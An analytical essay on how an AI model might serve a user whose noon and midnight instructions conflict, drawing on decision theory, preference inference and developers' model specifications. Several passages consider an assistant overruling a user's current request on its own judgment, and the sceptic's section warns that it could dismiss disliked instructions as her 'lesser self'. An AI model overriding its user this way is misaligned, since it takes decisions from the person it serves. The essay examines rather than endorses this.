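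Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes the Aggregate Utility Solution, in which a person scores each option by the values of her past, present and future selves, takes a weighted average of the scores and chooses the option with the highest average. He rejects the alternative view that a person's utilities don't really change. Much of his argument concerns how to set the weights.

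Suppose the assistant can order pizza, soup or nothing, and somehow knows how each self scores these options.

| | Nothing | Soup | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon self | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Midnight self | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Average with equal weights | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The composite favours soup for any weight on the noon self between about 22 and 73 per cent, so the assistant needn't set the weights precisely. The composite's main attraction is that it can find a compromise that neither of the first two designs would produce.

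The user never asked for soup, so the assistant would be following neither of her two instructions. The result also depends on the two selves using the same scale. If the midnight self's scores were four times as large, perhaps because everything feels more urgent late at night, pizza would beat soup by 20 to 19.5. The assistant would have to decide whether she feels more strongly at midnight or only reports her feelings in stronger terms.

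Pettigrew's own cases also differ from this one. Parenthood can change what someone cares about for decades, so leaving out her future values would ignore most of her life, whereas midnight hunger is gone by breakfast. The method doesn't require the selves to be agents, because a person can average the values she has at different times as she would weigh several criteria. But the less a passing mood resembles a lasting set of values, the less reason there is to include it in the average.

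The composite is more useful when nudges gradually change what a person values. A common test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person nudged approves of it by her own standards. As Pettigrew notes in a later paper, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worried that a nudge can change those standards, so that she approves only because she was nudged. If an assistant suggested a late snack every night, after a year its user might like late snacks and thank it for them. Pettigrew looks for a better test in his aggregate account, which gives weight to what the user valued before the suggestions started.

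### One principal with conflicting wishes

The last design treats the user as the only principal and her conflicting instructions as information about what she wants. At midnight the assistant reminds her of the block and asks whether anything has changed. If she says she missed dinner because of a late flight, it places the order, since the rule hadn't allowed for that. If she had forgotten the block and is glad of the reminder, it drops the order.

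She may also reply that nothing has changed and she wants the pizza anyway. The assistant is then unlikely to learn more but still has to act, so this design needs a rule for what to do when she insists.

The assistant can ask her at noon what kind of block she wants, so that she sets the rule herself. She might choose a reminder, a notice period, or a refusal that holds whatever she says later, unless she has missed a meal. The rule has authority because she made it for herself and can revise it tomorrow, so the assistant can follow it without siding with the noon self or supposing that self is wiser.

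The stakes are also much lower than in the psychiatric cases, because nobody uses force. When the assistant refuses to order a pizza, it only withholds its help, and the user can still phone the restaurant. If it also controlled her bank card and front door, the stakes would be higher, and a refusal with no exceptions would be hard to defend.

### Why watching her is not enough

An assistant can't learn what a user really wants from her behaviour alone, however long it watches her, so it can't avoid these questions that way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program observes what someone does and infers a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a score to each action in each situation.

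People don't always do what would get them the most reward, so the program must also infer how a person gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "planner", but it is unrelated to Thaler and Shefrin's planner, so "method of choosing" is clearer here. A method takes a reward function and produces a complete pattern of behaviour. The observer knows the pattern and has to infer both the reward function and the method from it.

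Four accounts of the user fit everything she does.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| A good night's sleep | Well at noon, badly when tired | Refusing the order |
| To block orders at noon and place them at midnight | Perfectly | Placing the order |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine that ignores what she wants | It makes no difference |
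| The opposite of whatever she asks for | As badly as possible | Refusing the order |

Under the first and last accounts, the assistant should do the same thing at midnight but not at noon, when the last account implies that it should ignore her request for a block. More observation can't show which account is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict her every action. They also proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a method of choosing that ignores the reward and produces what the person does.

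The last three accounts are absurd, and scientists usually rule out absurd hypotheses by preferring simpler alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account.

1. Any account that fits the user's behaviour also generates it, so the shortest such account can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour.
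2. A few extra lines turn a description of her behaviour into any of the three absurd accounts. Those accounts are therefore about as short as an account can be.
3. A sensible account has to specify each of her biases and how strong it is, so it is probably longer.
4. Reversing both the goals and the method in a sensible account gives another that is about as long and predicts the same behaviour, but says that she wants the opposite.

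The paper argues for the third step but does not prove it. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account was the shortest. A mistake could be serious, because whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The economists' models of the diner also made identical predictions, but they mostly disagreed about how many agents she contained, whereas these accounts disagree about what would be good for her. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the two, points out that someone who only wants predictions can use either of two theories that always predict the same data. An assistant that has to act on what the user wants can't treat such theories as interchangeable.

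### What would answer the problem

People attribute wishes and mistakes to one another every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative. An assistant needs such assumptions too, and later work has mostly tried to supply them.

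One approach assumes that people choose nearly rationally and has the program learn how they depart from rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising early attempt, which starts with a model of someone who makes only random errors and then adjusts it to fit a person whose errors are systematic. The approach depends heavily on its starting assumption, and Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since shown that even slightly wrong assumptions about how people choose can produce very large errors in the reward a program infers. The problem is therefore manageable if the assumptions are good, but nobody has found a way to do without them.

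The assistant could instead ask the user. If she says at breakfast that the pizza was a mistake, she seems to have ruled out three of the four accounts. Her remark is still only more behaviour, and someone who always says the opposite of what she thinks would say the same if she thought the pizza was a good idea. Few people will worry about that possibility, but Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more practical problem, that people's judgements of their own values change with something as minor as the order of the questions. An assistant that asks "Do you still want to protect your sleep?" may get a different answer from one that asks "Are you hungry?"

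Dividing the user into a planner and a doer gives the assistant two reward functions instead of one, and someone still has to decide which it should promote. Calling the planner far-sighted and the doer tempted is already a normative assumption, though perhaps a good one.

### Agents made of agents

AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has argued that the field lacks a theory of agents composed of other agents. Game theory describes how separate players deal with one another, but it offers much less on how a player relates to its own parts.

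Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) propose a mathematical theory of this kind in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and treat a high probability as a sign that the agent favours the outcome and tends to bring it about. They define the agent's welfare when an outcome occurs as the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome, because developers train language models to maximise this measure on text.

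Suppose there are two outcomes, food and no food. The noon sub-agent gives food a probability of 0.2, and the midnight sub-agent gives it 0.9. Lee and colleagues combine the two sub-agents with equal weights by multiplying their probabilities for each outcome and taking the square root. That gives √(0.2 × 0.9) = 0.424 for food and √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.283 for no food. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4, the combined agent's probabilities.

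A sub-agent benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own. With natural logarithms, joining lowers the noon sub-agent's expected welfare from −0.50 to −1.05 and the midnight sub-agent's from −0.33 to −0.98.

Other weights wouldn't rescue the arrangement. If a sub-agent gives food a probability of x and the combined agent gives it p, the sub-agent gains

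(p − x) × log [x / (1 − x)].

A sub-agent that favours food, with x above 0.5, therefore gains only if p is higher than x. One that favours the no-food outcome gains only if p is lower than x. But p always lies between the two sub-agents' probabilities, so both lose if they favour different outcomes, and if both favour food, the one with the higher x loses. Lee and colleagues used a similar argument to prove that when there are only two outcomes, two sub-agents with different probabilities cannot both gain.

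A third outcome makes agreement possible. Suppose both sub-agents give soup a probability of 0.7. The noon sub-agent gives 0.299 to eating nothing and 0.001 to pizza, while the midnight one reverses those two figures. The combined agent gives soup about 0.95, because each sub-agent nearly rules out the other's alternative. The welfare of both rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Tossing a coin each night to decide which sub-agent gets its way would not achieve this. Such a lottery amounts to averaging their probabilities, and Lee and colleagues proved that simple averaging never benefits some members without harming others, however many outcomes there are.

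In practice, this suggests that an assistant should look for a third option before choosing between two instructions. That advice is common sense, but the theorem explains why a yes-or-no question brings out the conflict.

### A sceptic's reply

A sceptic can start with the definition of welfare, by which the noon sub-agent would be best off if food never came, even though it gives food a probability of 0.2. "Benefit" therefore doesn't mean getting the mixture of outcomes the sub-agent would produce, and someone who wants an occasional pizza would not recognise her wish in this definition.

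Lee and colleagues also proved a theorem that gives the sceptic a better argument. Any agent in their theory can be split into as many different sub-agents as one likes. The combined agent above gives food odds of 3 to 2. With equal weights, its odds are the square root of the product of its sub-agents' odds, so any two sub-agents whose odds multiply to 2.25 produce the same agent. The original pair gave food probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, but a pair with probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.69 gives the same result. Finding that a user's behaviour divides neatly into a noon agent and a midnight agent is therefore no evidence that she contains them. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler found the same for rankings.

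Lee and colleagues accept a version of this. They write that their results don't require the components to be interpretable by humans or identifiable as particular circuits in a trained model. Their theory describes how sub-agents would combine if there were any, and they leave finding them to others.

An assistant that tried to serve every sub-agent would also never reach a final set to serve, since each one splits into more. It couldn't assume that helping the whole would help the parts, either. Lee and colleagues proved that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses.

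The sceptic's last point is that choosing between a user's selves would give an assistant power over her. Earlier theories looked for an arbiter inside the person, but this one would be a separate party, built by a company. It could attribute any instruction it disagreed with to her lesser self. A food-delivery firm could just as easily decide that her hungry self was the authentic one. If the user is the only principal, the assistant can still disagree with her, but it can't claim to be following her orders when it overrules her.

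### Whom the developers say their models serve

The companies that build these assistants define whom the assistants serve by role. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the October 2026 version in these terms. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative because, as *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone.

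This chain of command ranks different parties, but the user's noon and midnight messages have the same rank. In the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, a later message supersedes an earlier one from the same level. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so by default the midnight message takes precedence.

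The new version softens this default. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider both what the user appears to want now and how she might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. The example is an angry email she might regret sending. The model can raise the point and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is close to the fourth design.

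The rule about predictions stops the assistant from refusing her the pizza because it expects her to regret it. The rule is less helpful about the block, because she did decide on that, twelve hours earlier. Under the Spec, the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend, so it could remind her of the block. But that context shouldn't override the details of a request, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the new guidance.

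The user could still get a firmer block through the chain of command, in which developers outrank users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, so a user who changes one at noon can presumably change it back at midnight. But she could sign up for an application whose developer has told the model to refuse late orders. The developer would then hold her to her earlier choice, as Ulysses's crew held him to his, and she could read the terms before she signed up.

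Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also defines principals by role: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term wellbeing. It also warns against technology that serves short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. Claude therefore has to rely more on judgment and less on rules at midnight, but it isn't supposed to pick out a long-term self and take orders from it.

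Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email may be one of the obvious ones, since hardly anyone objects to being asked whether they are sure. A user who said at noon, "Don't listen to me tonight", is a harder case, because her considered wish was for the assistant to ignore her later wish.
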